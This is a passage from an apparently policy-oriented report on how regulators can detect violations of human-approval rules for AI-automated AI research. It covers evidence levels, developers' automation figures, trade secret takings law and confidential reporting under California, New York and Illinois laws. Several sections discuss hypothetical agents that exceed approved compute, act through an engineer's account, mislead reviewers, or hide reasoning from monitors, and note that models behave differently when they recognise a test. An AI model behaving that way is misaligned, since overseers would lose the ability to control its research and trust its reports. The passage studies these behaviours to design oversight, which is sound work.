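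Deletion dates matter because yearly risks accumulate. If q, the yearly chance of a leak, is 2%, a file that stays with one holder for eight years has a 15% chance of leaking. Some of the vetting records at risk in the chemical security intrusion were that old. The benefit is smaller for training methods than this figure suggests, because an eight-year-old method is worth very little. A deletion date also would not have stopped a theft that took six minutes.

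A regulator can reduce the risk of a shared archive by keeping each developer's files in a different system under a different encryption key, so that an intruder who opens one does not automatically get the rest. Emailing the files undoes this separation, because an inbox mixes everything its owner has received. Access logs do less to prevent a theft, but someone who reads them can stop one sooner, and they help the regulator work out afterwards which companies to warn.

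SIFMA goes much further than the bank regulators, arguing that companies should not share their most sensitive cybersecurity data outside the firm at all. The same exemption for AI developers would remove much of the risk of a leak, but only by cutting out much of the inspection, since inspectors could not check the safeguards on internal models.

A subtler weakness of on-site reading is that the company controls the evidence. It can see from its access log which entries the inspectors spent time on, and infer what they suspect. Inspectors who left without a copy may also be unable to prove six months later that someone has changed the file. A regulator could solve part of this problem by keeping a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents of a long experiment log, but it cannot be used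 to recover a log that the developer has deleted.

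## How much technical detail detection needs

Collecting fewer secrets limits what a regulator can lose, but it also leaves less evidence for detecting violations. How much evidence a regulator needs depends on the rule it enforces. Evidence about AI-automated AI research falls into roughly five levels, from totals that fit on a page to everything a rival would need to build a similar model. Much of this evidence concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps.

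| Level of evidence | Violations it can reveal | What it misses | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aggregate figures: computing and staff time by activity | Research use of a model during a compulsory wait; a large shift of work to AI agents | Any single decision | The company's resources and priorities |
| 2. Approval records: who proposed, approved and merged each change (added it to the main code), and when | Missing approvals, late approvals, approvals by the wrong person | Approvals given without review; agents working through a person's account | The pace of research and the names of key staff |
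| 3. Agent transcripts: the instructions, written reasoning and actions of AI agents | Empty approvals; agents choosing the work themselves; attempts to mislead a reviewer | Conversations elsewhere; reasoning that the model does not write down | Methods under test, including those that failed |
| 4. Source code and experiment settings | A run that differs from the approved one; a way around the approval system | Who made a decision, and why | Working methods, with much of the trial and error already done |
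| 5. The full recipe: architecture, data and training | A breach of a rule about the design itself | Who did the work | Nearly everything except the weights and the team's skill |

The order is only approximate. When an agent edits training code, its transcript usually contains pieces of that code, along with failed ideas that don't appear in the finished version. The developer's risk therefore probably increases most in going from disclosing approval records to disclosing agent transcripts.

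### Measures that need no recipe

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people still oversee it. None requires a developer to reveal a model's architecture, training data or training method.

- Six are totals, averages or surveys: the yearly fall in computing needed for a given test score, staff views on how much AI speeds them up, researchers' use of time, the number of researchers, the division of computing between activities, and computing's share of research spending.
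- Four are tests: of models' research skills, of models against people and mixed teams, of models' tendency to misbehave, and of whether the company's oversight would catch a model under instructions to sabotage research.
- Four concern particular decisions, incidents and permissions: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, defects in AI-generated work, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and the actions that AI systems may take with or without approval.

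A measure can be sensitive even if it reveals no technical methods. Chan and colleagues give their highest sensitivity rating to how a company divides its computing power, which would show rivals how much it has, and to AI's role in high-stakes decisions, which would show the company's strategy. They still say governments should collect both measures, through confidential reports that might take the form of industry-wide totals.

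Some of the measures are easy to report but hard to interpret. One is computing's share of research spending. A developer that spends $9 billion on research computing and $1 billion on all other research costs has a share of 90%, whether thousands of agents did its research or it paid for one enormous training run that people designed. Chan and colleagues also point out that many of the measures lag behind events, so a worrying figure may arrive after the best time to act.

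Aggregate figures can be enough to check compliance with some rules, if the developer breaks the figures down finely. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so a regulator that received only the total would have seen almost no change.

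Figures broken down by model, activity and date could likewise reveal that a developer used a new model for research on day three of a 14-day wait. The developer would have to report the figures honestly but would not have to say what the research was.

### How two developers grade themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic said none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

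*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages between staff, and sorted them into a tree of 542 groups. Claude then researched how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

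The lack of a standard method matters because the way a company divides its work can change the result. Suppose AI leads all the coding at a company and people choose all the experiments. AI leads 75% of the categories if the company splits coding into three categories and counts choosing experiments as one, but only 25% if it does the reverse. Weighting the categories by hours or importance would help, but someone at the company would still choose the weights.

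The figure also gives little information about how closely people supervise agents, which would interest a regulator most. Someone who reads every line of an agent's work and someone who glances at the result could both count as supervising it.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met this goal according to its own metrics. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

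OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. This ratio counts running time, so eight hours an agent spends on a failed idea count as much as eight hours on a good one. The human count includes managers and people who build research infrastructure, and the agent count covers most but not all agent use. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats the ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

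OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This offers little reassurance about who makes the decisions, because planning doesn't take many words. An agent can choose an experiment in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to run it.

These weaknesses don't show that Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures are false. Outsiders can identify the problems because both companies published more about their methods than they had to. Incentives could change under regulation, though. A company courting investors may like a high automation figure, but Chan and colleagues warn that a company that fears government intervention could understate it.

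Even an accurate figure needs a rule for what values would trigger limits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the companies publishing such measures have not proposed these values, and that none of the measures addresses whether staff understand the work.

### The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues put first

Charnock and colleagues sort their proposed disclosures about internal models into four categories and consider the risks of each.

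| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risks | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores; relation to public models; share of internal computing | Reveals strategy; encourages rivals to race; frequent testing is a burden | Delay publication; summarise computing figures; test after major updates or every 90 days |
| Usage | Kinds of task; time without human steering; share of training changes that experts review | Reveals workflows and new uses of AI; attracts scrutiny | Publish summaries; give details to trusted outsiders |
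| Safety mitigations | Monitors; attempts to defeat them; scores on misalignment tests | Exposes vulnerabilities; damages reputation | Redact public versions; use secure file transfer |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; staff rules; who has access | Damages reputation; discourages honest self-examination; lets companies point to weaker rivals as an excuse | Publish summaries; keep outside reviews confidential |

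Companies could answer most of these questions with aggregate figures or short descriptions. The category on safety mitigations distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Charnock and colleagues think a company can usually describe its alignment practices without exposing a specific weakness, but that details of its monitors need more protection.

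They would start with four disclosures that they believe offer large benefits at little cost to companies:

- the worrying behaviours that the company monitors, and its planned responses
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- the safety mitigations in place for internal models
- the proportion of changes to frontier training that a human expert reviews, and the methods of review

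Only the last of these deals directly with whether people still control the research. The other three would help a regulator judge how dangerous an internal model might be, but a company could answer them fully even if its agents broke an approval rule every night. Charnock and colleagues designed the list to make internal use more transparent, not to enforce a ban, so this limitation isn't a flaw.

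They admit that outsiders may find a report hard to verify, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published safety framework creates a written record that officials can later hold against them. This seems plausible when a company is describing its policies, but less so when it has broken a ban, because it then has a strong reason to lie and the written record helps only if somebody discovers the truth. Outside checks are possible, though. Charnock and colleagues mention a 2026 risk assessment for which four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their strongest internal models.

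### Testing an approval rule

Suppose a law bars AI systems from choosing and launching training experiments without human approval, and one developer's agents propose and launch 3,000 experiments in a month. The developer reports that its managers approved all of them and spent 50 hours doing so.

The managers spent fifty hours on 3,000 experiments, an average of one minute each. That might be enough time if most experiments repeated earlier ones with a small change. These aggregate figures would give an inspector a reason to look further, but they would not identify a violation.

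**Approval records.** The inspector compares the list of launches with the list of approvals and finds 40 experiments with no approval and 25 that a manager approved after they started. All 65 broke the rule, and the company's report was wrong. The inspector established this without learning what any of the experiments tested.

The inspector reading the night's log in the report's first section needed the description of each change because the rule covered only frontier models. The fictional law covers every training experiment, so names and times are enough to detect a violation. A regulator can therefore reduce the secrets it needs by writing a simpler, broader rule, though such a rule also burdens more harmless work.

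The comparison works only if the list of launches is complete. A developer that kept an experiment off both lists would pass, unless the inspector also checked what the chips had been used for, which a later section covers.

Approval records are much weaker evidence of whether anybody reviewed the experiments. A manager who approved 212 of them in nine minutes, or about one every two and a half seconds, would look careless but may have read the proposals the day before. Another manager who clicked "approve" every ten minutes without reading anything would leave a normal record. Chan and colleagues raise the same problem with lists of what AI systems may do, since human approval "could be perfunctory" in practice.

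Managers are likely to be more tempted to approve without reading, because a manager who reads carefully holds up everyone else. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of it.

To establish that a particular approval was empty, the inspector needs agent transcripts and interviews that show what the manager saw and did. A transcript might show that an agent sent a 12-page plan and got the reply "go ahead" four seconds later. Or it might show that the manager did review the agent's summary, but that the summary left out the most important change they were approving.

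Transcripts can also show whether a person or an AI agent chose an experiment. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the approval records name the engineer. In another case, a manager might tell an agent to "improve the maths score" and let it pick and launch 300 experiments under that one approval. The developer would say that a person approved them all, and the inspector would object that an AI system chose them. The transcript would show what happened, but the law would still have to define how specific an approval must be.

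The inspector can also ask the manager what an experiment tested and why it was worth running. A manager who can't explain any of ten recently approved experiments probably didn't review them. Failing to explain a few is weaker evidence, because people forget, and the manager may have discussed an experiment in person without leaving a transcript. Interviews also reveal research methods to the inspector, but they create no archive unless someone takes detailed notes.

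No inspector could read every transcript at a large developer. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, according to Mint, and Business Today reports that this is one or two in every 1,000, which would mean a total of 50 million to 100 million a week. The system passes only about 50 a week to human reviewers, although staff also see some of their own agents' work. An inspector would therefore have to take a sample, and a later section explains how to calculate its size.

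Approval records help an inspector choose which transcripts to read. In the example, the inspector could start with the 212 rapid approvals and a random selection of the rest, reading those transcripts on the developer's premises. Without the random selection, managers could avoid inspection simply by waiting longer before approving.

A regulator can test managers' review of AI agents' proposals without reading many transcripts. Chan and colleagues propose controlled experiments in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and counts how often its oversight catches the attempt. A regulator could adapt this by having agents submit harmless but obviously flawed proposals among the real ones. If managers approved 18 out of 20, their review would be largely ineffective. The test would reveal almost nothing about the company's methods, but it could not show whether anyone had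 reviewed a particular real experiment. Managers might also read more carefully if they knew they were being tested.

**Source code and settings.** Code becomes useful if the inspector suspects that an agent ran something different from what the manager approved. For example, an agent might get permission for a small trial and then launch it with 50 times the approved computing power. The inspector could compare the approved settings with the launched ones, or only the cryptographic hashes of the two files.

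An inspector might also read the program that launches experiments, to see whether an agent can start one without approval. That program contains much less of the company's valuable know-how than the training code. Because "access to source code" could cover either, a regulator should ask for the part it needs.

The full training recipe, meaning the architecture, the data mixture and every training method, would add little to this investigation because it does not record who chose an experiment or whether a manager read the proposal. It might help if the developer claimed that a job only tested a finished model and so fell outside the rule, but the job's code would normally show whether it trained anything.

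Harder questions need more detail. METR's November assessment of Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up research, which no list of approvals could show. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR received test scores for unreleased models, estimates of model progress, and interviews with researchers. Even with this access, a lot of uncertainty remained. METR found that the pace had nearly doubled, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate.

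Anthropic redacted much of METR's report before publication. McCandlish argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Regulators would have to handle this kind of secret to enforce a law that limited the pace of research, but mostly wouldn't need to for one that required human approval.

### When the architecture is safety evidence

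The usefulness of transcripts depends on the model doing most of its long reasoning in text. Many current language models solve difficult problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each pass through the network does a limited amount of calculation and adds a small piece of text, which later passes can use. The model therefore has to write out most of a long argument, and a person or a monitor can read it.

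A developer could instead build a model that feeds its internal numbers back into itself for many steps and produces words only at the end. This could make the model more efficient, because those numbers can carry more information than a word. But the transcript would contain the instructions, the actions and the answer, with little or none of the reasoning in between.

Such a design makes the architecture itself safety evidence, because an inspector could not tell from a short transcript whether the model had done little reasoning or had done a great deal that the transcript didn't show. The inspector could still use the approval records to spot a missing approval, but would lose one of the best ways to find out whether an agent had deliberately misled a manager who gave approval.

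For the exception, the inspector needs to know how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down, and which parts of its working the company's monitors can read. The number of layers, the data mixture and most of the training methods have no bearing on this. Even so, the answer may be a valuable secret that fits in a sentence, since a rival would learn that the unusual design works in a frontier model. A 2026 dispute over access to architectures, covered in a later section, shows that developers and outsiders disagree on how to handle such information.

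Test results could replace some of the architectural detail. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose scores on tests of monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning. A score would reveal less to a rival than a description of the design would. But Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good score might not predict behaviour in ordinary work. A model's behaviour under test can't distort a description of its architecture, though the developer could still misdescribe it.

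A conventional architecture doesn't guarantee reliable transcripts either. Chan and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can be misleading, or can be a justification produced after the fact. An inspector should therefore compare what an agent wrote with what it did, and treat a readable chain of thought as useful but inconclusive evidence.

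## Trade secret law when a government compels disclosure

An inspector who asks for agent transcripts or a description of a model's architecture is asking for trade secrets, and a developer may object that the government has to pay for them. In the United States, this objection rests on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays compensation.

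Information can remain a trade secret after a confidential filing but not after publication, so the strength of a trade secret objection depends on where the information goes. The main court cases concern publication or help to competitors, so they are less relevant to a regulator that reads a secret and keeps it confidential.

### What the government promised Monsanto

Pesticide makers had to give proprietary data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a product. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged how the agency could use this data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be private property under the Takings Clause. Musser explains that, for a period when the statute had promised secrecy, the EPA could not use a company's data to approve generic competitors without compensating the company.

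The result was different where the statute had told companies the conditions in advance. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a law firm's note to clients, quotes the Court's reasoning that if a company knows the conditions on which it submits data, and those conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest, a voluntary submission in return for the benefits of registration "can hardly be called a taking". The same data could therefore have strong protection or almost none, depending on the law in force when the company submitted it.

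*Monsanto* also shows that an agency can take a trade secret without publishing it. An AI regulator might do the same if it passed one developer's unpublished method for monitoring agents to a rival that needed a better one.

### Total loss and partial loss

A court first asks whether a regulation has eliminated "all economically beneficial use" of the property. If it has, the regulation is automatically a taking. This is the total-loss rule, which Musser calls the total wipeout rule. If some value remains, the court weighs three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978):

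- how far the regulation reduced the property's value
- whether it interfered with expectations that the owner reasonably relied on when investing
- the "character" of the government's action, including how closely it resembles an ordinary seizure of property

Musser remarks that the meaning of the last factor is often mysterious.

It is hard to say whether publishing a training recipe causes a total loss, because the answer depends on what counts as the property. The developer can still train models with the recipe, so some value remains if the property is the recipe itself. But the loss is total if the property is the right to keep others from having the recipe, since competitors can now use it and the developer can never again stop them.

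In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. One of the two judges in the majority reasoned that publication completely destroys a trade secret, so the law caused a total loss. The other thought the total-loss rule should apply only to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway.

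The disagreement made no difference to the tobacco companies, but it could matter a lot to an AI developer. If a law made a developer publish its training recipe, the total-loss rule would give the developer an automatic right to compensation. Under *Penn Central*, the government could still argue that the public's need for the information justified the loss. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) reported no known case, as of January 2026, in which anyone had won a trade secret claim by arguing that a taking was automatic. One judge's opinion in *Philip Morris* is therefore weak support for that argument.

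### xAI's challenge to California

The leading AI case concerns California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics that a summary must cover. They include:

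- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the approximate number of data points
- whether the data include copyrighted or personal material
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law also covers models released since 2022, and Hattingh notes that it has no exception for trade secrets.

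xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies develop their models. It argues that the law is a taking under both the automatic rule and the *Penn Central* test. xAI also claims that the law violates its freedom of speech and is unconstitutionally vague.

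On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. He agreed that xAI had the right to sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcement. But xAI had not identified its secrets. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

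According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. His decision therefore leaves open whether California would have to compensate a company for making it publish an actual trade secret.

xAI came closer on free speech, where Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win but not a likelihood. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state has more freedom to regulate, because they help customers choose between models. PPC Land reports that he distinguished a duty to inform the public directly from a duty to report to the government. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, a direct duty generally faces the strictest constitutional test unless it concerns commercial speech. A law that made developers publish how they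 approve internal experiments would probably be harder to defend as commercial speech, because customers aren't buying the experiments.

xAI appealed on 17 March, according to the court record cited in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). (CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supports the law.) At the hearing on 18 November the appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Even if xAI loses the appeal, it could return to the trial court with specific evidence about its datasets.

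### Why a more detailed duty could fare differently

Supporters of AB 2013 emphasise how little it requires. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, told the appeals court that developers don't have to hand over datasets, identify proprietary algorithms or reveal source code. This is a good defence of AB 2013, but it would not work for a law that required any of those things.

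Hattingh gives the example of a developer with a new method for filtering training data. The developer can say publicly that it filters its data without revealing the method. AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose such a method or how they divide data between pre-training and later training. If a law did require either, a developer could point to a specific secret, which xAI failed to do.

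The same reasoning applies to records of AI-automated research. A developer would usually struggle to find a trade secret in the percentage of training changes that people reviewed, but could easily find several in a year of agent transcripts. If a law required it to publish those transcripts, the developer could show a judge the exact lines that rivals would copy, and the judge could keep that filing sealed.

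Even when a law requires more detail, the developer could lose, because the public interest in the information may also be greater. Hattingh expects California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer from challenge than AB 2013, partly because they address catastrophic risks. Both laws also exempt trade secrets, as the next section explains.

The developer's expectations would matter too. xAI says it did not learn of AB 2013 until a year after it began operating. Hattingh replies that a company in such a new industry could not reasonably expect to stay unregulated, especially in a state that already requires disclosure of the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware. A legislature can strengthen its position by announcing early which research records it may demand. It has a weaker case for applying a new duty to past releases, because a developer can avoid a future duty by leaving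 the market but cannot undo a release from 2022.

### What binds officials after a filing

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal personnel to disclose trade secrets their agency holds, but only when the disclosure is "not authorized by law", so another statute can remove the protection. Baker Botts warns that an AI transparency law might do this, perhaps without its drafters intending it. Existing statutes differ widely. The EPA may release pesticide formulas even when they contain trade secrets, whereas the Food and Drug Administration may not reveal how companies make drugs.

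The Act covers only federal personnel, so a state agency needs its own secrecy rules, and a law that sends files to outside reviewers should separately bind those reviewers to secrecy. The Act also does not compensate a developer if a hacker steals its files from the regulator.

Members of the public, including competitors, can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may withhold confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court dropped an earlier requirement to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

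That change could protect records that would embarrass a developer, even if they have no value to a competitor. Suppose a developer's approval log shows that managers approved hundreds of experiments without reading them. A rival would gain little from learning this, so the agency might have had to release the log under the old test. Under *Argus Leader*, the agency can withhold it if the developer kept it private and the agency promised to do the same.

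In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), another federal appeals court held that an agency does not lose the exemption by making broad promises of "transparency," because such promises are not an explicit statement that it will release confidential information.

### Writing a law that can survive a challenge

Musser suggests four ways legislators could reduce the risk of losing a takings case, but stresses that nobody can predict how courts will rule.

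Legislators can start by asking whether they need disclosure at all. Musser points out that a company might prefer a numerical standard for fairness to a duty to publish its training data. A law on automated research could similarly limit how long agents may run without human review. The company would not have to publish anything, but an inspector would still need records to check that it obeyed the limit.

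If a company must submit information to get a benefit, such as a licence to operate a model, the law need not guarantee permanent secrecy. Without that guarantee, the company would have less reason under *Monsanto* to expect secrecy. Musser recommends stating clearly whether and when the agency may publish the material.

Refusing to promise any secrecy could weaken the protection against public records requests, because the court in *Argus Leader* relied partly on an assurance of privacy. A regulator that wanted to be free to publish one dangerous finding might expose a whole archive to requests from competitors. The law could instead guarantee secrecy in general and list narrow exceptions, such as an immediate threat to public safety. The developer would then have a stronger takings claim if the regulator published something outside the exceptions, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for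 keeping the rest of the archive confidential.

Musser's most important proposal is probably a procedure for claiming compensation. The First Circuit struck down the whole Massachusetts law because it gave tobacco companies no way to claim compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system that required companies to arbitrate the value of their data before going to court, even though the EPA oversaw the arbitration. With such a procedure, a developer that proved a taking would probably receive compensation while the law stayed in force.

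An arbitrator would have trouble pricing a training method. As calculated earlier, a method that halves the computing needed for training could be worth between two months and a year of progress. If each month were worth a hypothetical $100 million to the developer, the award could range from $200 million to $1.2 billion. Compensation also would not reduce the security risk of publishing the method.

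Finally, Musser advises governments to be ready to defend their laws in court. Governments do not always have to pay for property taken in an emergency, and states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property to protect public health. A government could argue that information about the safety testing of frontier models deserves similar treatment, but courts might not accept the comparison.

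### The unconstitutional conditions objection

Some scholars argue that a government cannot avoid paying companies for publishing their trade secrets just by warning them that it may do so. They rely on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. On this view, even a state that could refuse to license a model could not make the developer surrender its trade secrets as a condition of the licence. Other scholars think a company has no takings claim if the statute never promised secrecy. Musser calls the question unsettled.

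The disagreement depends largely on whether the company has a real choice. California can argue that xAI accepts the disclosure duty by choosing to do business in the state. That argument is weaker for rules on internal research, because a developer may never sell the model. It could avoid the duty only by stopping the research or moving it elsewhere, so its submission looks less voluntary than Monsanto's. Legislators who want to regulate internal research should therefore not rely only on declining to promise secrecy, but should also provide for compensation.

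### Reporting to a regulator alone

These problems mostly disappear if the regulator keeps what it receives. The *Penn Central* factors show the difference for a log that contains a valuable training recipe:

| Factor | The developer must publish the log | The developer gives the log to a regulator, which keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | Competitors can use the recipe, so the developer loses its exclusive advantage | The recipe stays secret, but the risk of a leak rises |
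| Expectations | The developer has a strong claim if the law promised secrecy when it created or submitted the log | The developer has a weak claim, because companies in other industries already file secrets with agencies |
| Character of the action | The government gives a private asset to everyone, including rivals | The government inspects records to enforce a rule |

Under the invented leak rates used earlier, sharing the secret with three new holders added 4.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of losing it. For a recipe worth $100 million, that is an expected loss of about $4 million in the first year. The developer could reasonably object to this cost, but it is far from a total loss.

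A developer that used the Takings Clause to resist a confidential reporting duty would probably fail. Neither *Monsanto* nor *Philip Morris* treated a confidential filing as a taking in itself, though neither involved anything as sensitive as a frontier developer's research records. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest in the information AB 2013 requires without harming developers as much.

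The law puts tighter limits on what the regulator does with the information after obtaining it. A regulator that has promised secrecy may have to compensate the developer if it publishes a method or uses it to help a competitor. The regulator can still tell the public that a developer broke an approval rule 65 times, since that finding reveals nothing about how the developer trains its models.

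## Confidential reports under American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large AI developers to report to a state office on the risks of using their models internally. The offices must keep these reports confidential, so in principle a developer can explain its research practices to the state without revealing them to competitors. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin a year after that.

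These duties apply to "large frontier developers". All three laws define such a developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

### A report's route in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must do this every three months unless it gives the office another "reasonable schedule" in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal where the developer can file the summary.

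The office must restrict the summary to staff with a specific need to know. The summary is also exempt from the state's public records law, so a competitor can't obtain it with a records request.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Reportable incidents include deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

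The law's redaction rules apply to documents the developer publishes, mainly its "frontier AI framework", a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The developer may remove material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

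### What New York and Illinois do differently

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final act on 27 March 2026 and that a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run it. The act's text (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows California's law, with the same grounds for redaction and the same five-year retention rule. But developers need the office's agreement to report on any schedule other than quarterly, and they have only 72 hours to report an incident. The office may also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, which California's law does not expressly allow. Sharing could help officials connect information, but giving more people access increases the risk of a leak.

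The New York law also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports filed under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably follow the legislature's obvious intention, but a developer might want the legislature to correct the section number before it files sensitive information.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions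 of published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site and can forbid copying.

The audit covers the framework, the internal-use summaries, the redactions and the law's ban on false statements. An auditor could therefore report that a developer had blacked out something harmless or sent the state a misleading summary. The audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the law.

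The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The law exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from records requests, although it never requires a developer to provide one.

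| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer files | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; incident reports within 15 days | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; incident reports within 72 hours | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; incident reports within 72 hours; a redacted audit report each year |
| Who reads it | Office of Emergency Services staff who need to know | The new financial services office, and other agencies it chooses | The emergency management agency and the attorney general; the auditor sees unredacted material |
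| What the developer may withhold | Secrets in public documents; any detail it leaves out of a summary | The same | The same, plus secrets in the state's copy of the audit report |
| Who can challenge the withholding | The attorney general, by suing | The attorney general, by suing | The auditor, in its report; the attorney general, by suing |

None of the three laws sets out a procedure for disputing a redaction. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unjustified redactions should count as non-compliant. But the attorney general would first need some reason to think that the redacted material wasn't really secret.

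### What a summary would show

In the earlier hypothetical, a developer's AI agents launched 3,000 training experiments in a month, 65 of them without a manager's prior approval. The developer now has to write its quarterly summary for California.

Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal models a developer should disclose. According to Kwon and Casper, the law also doesn't require developers to disclose the underlying evaluation data, or define which changes to a system call for an updated disclosure between reports. The developer could truthfully write that it had tested its research agents, found no serious risk of mass casualties, and seen no attempt to escape its control, without telling the office anything about the 65 experiments.

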